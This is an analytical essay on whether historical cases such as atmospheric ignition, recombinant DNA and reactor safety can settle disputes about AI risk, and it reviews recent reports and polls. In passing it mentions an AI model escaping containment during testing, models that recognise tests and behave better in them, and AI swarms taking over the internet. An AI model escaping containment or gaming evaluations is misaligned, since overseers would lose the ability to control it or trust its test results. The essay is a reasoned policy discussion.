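Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responds to Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he worried that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The commentator argues that the Manhattan Project's scientists took seriously the extreme possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, worked through the physics, and went ahead only when the evidence was strong enough. On this view, people who warn about AI should be held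 to the same discipline and should separate what could happen from how likely it is.

That last point is sound, but the account of the history is tidier than the record supports. The only surviving report dates from a year after Trinity, and nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s. The lesson also depends on who has to provide the evidence. Teller's colleagues, who were building the bomb, tried to show that it would not ignite the air, and they did not wait for him to prove that it would. Following their example would mean asking Anthropic and OpenAI for evidence of safety, which is more or less what Tegmark wants.

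Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use history to choose policies rather than to estimate danger. The state's governor had asked for advice after vetoing an AI safety bill. Their first case is the internet, where early design decisions had effects that lasted for decades. They take this as a reason to assess the risks of AI before habits and investments form around it. From consumer products and energy, they conclude that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but have someone independent verify its safety claims. They therefore recommend protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders test models and collecting reports of harm after release.

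They also argue that evidence should include simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already occurred. This is sensible for a technology whose worst effects may come late, although it leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should get. The historical cases can't show how dangerous AI is, because independent verification would be just as useful for a product that turned out to be harmless as it would have been for cigarettes.

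A third use of history is to check old predictions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief in ever-faster technological change back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied it to thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that machines would inevitably transform humanity, though nobody could yet predict how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later accepted that each technology levels off, but claimed that new ones replace it reliably enough to keep overall progress exponential.

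Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society disagree with sceptics mainly about how history works, and that knowing how AI models work gives nobody special authority on that question. They also warn that believing the transformation is inevitable makes companies and countries race to achieve it first.

Adams's failure is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he was extrapolating from coal, while today's forecasters can measure the thing they are forecasting. Failed predictions are also easy to collect, so a fair test would need to list technological forecasts from each period, including those by sceptics, and count how many came true.

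### What ended the uncertainty in earlier cases

Analogies are more useful when they are more specific. In the earlier cases, people reduced what they did not know by at least one of five means: settled theory, a natural experiment, accident statistics, contained trials or reversible steps.

Physicists studying atmospheric ignition had a settled theory of how hot gases lose energy, so they could compare the heat lost with the most that fusion might add. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Bommasani and colleagues write of the "immaturity of the scientific foundations" of modern AI, including the lack of a rigorous science of testing it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that reliable forecasts are especially hard to make if AI systems begin to improve themselves. However, the laws of physics apply to every machine, and the same paper points out that even an AI far beyond human ability would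 not be omnipotent. RAND's count of warheads resembles LA-602 because it compares two quantities and does not depend on how clever the attacker is. But it rules out only one pathway, and only if nobody builds more warheads, whereas LA-602 dealt with nearly everything the physicists feared.

Cosmic rays provided a natural experiment for colliders, and polio vaccines contaminated with SV40 provided an accidental one for recombinant DNA. There seems to be no such experiment for AI more capable than people. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton told the BBC. Companies and governments can do things no individual can, and people keep them more or less under control, but they are an imperfect comparison because they consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. The everyday use of today's models is also a large experiment, and it has not caused a catastrophe.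 But today's models differ from more capable AI in the respect that matters, their capability, much as the Brookhaven reviewers worried that collisions on the Moon differed in an important way from those in a collider.

Accident statistics eventually made it possible to check the risk calculations for reactors and the space shuttle. AI began to build a similar record in 2026, with the attack on Hugging Face and the 80 incidents that California alleges against OpenAI. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, observes that investigators traced the recent incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering flaws, which companies can correct with known security practices, as other industries did to become safer. But calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as reactor-years for reactor accidents, and nobody publishes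 how many hours AI agents work or how many dangerous opportunities they pass up.

The record also goes out of date quickly. Suppose developers have released 60 leading models without a catastrophe. By the rule used for reactors, the chance of a catastrophe could still be 3/60, or 1 in 20, for each model. This assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the last, but companies build new models to do more than earlier ones.

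Contained trials settled most of the worry about recombinant DNA, and AI is better suited to such trials than its critics sometimes suggest. Developers can run a model thousands of times, switch its safeguards on and off, and record everything it does. The Breakthrough writers compare these tests to the flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft to its limits. In July 2026, however, a model under test got out of its containment. Biologists could trust their containment partly because K-12 was weak outside the laboratory and did not look for a way out. With AI, the strongest models are the ones most worth testing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Companies can strengthen the barriers, as OpenAI has done since, but they have to check again with each generation of models that the barriers hold.

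The last means is to take steps that people can undo, as Collingridge recommended and as American officials did when they stopped the swine flu vaccinations. AI development and deployment are reversible to a considerable degree. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so a company can withdraw one in an afternoon. OpenAI has paused and resumed training more than once. Governments can also restrict access. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

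Some steps are harder to undo, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may then have a copy. Sinsheimer made the same objection about bacteria that escape and multiply. Dependence on AI can also build up without any single decision that people would think to reverse. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

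This may happen first in the developers' own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about companies passing that work to AI. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers thought AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, while 35% expected this to take between 3 and 25 years. A company that has handed over its research can still switch the models off, but if its staff no longer understand the work well enough to continue it, the research would stop altogether. Managers facing a competitor would find that much harder than withdrawing a product.
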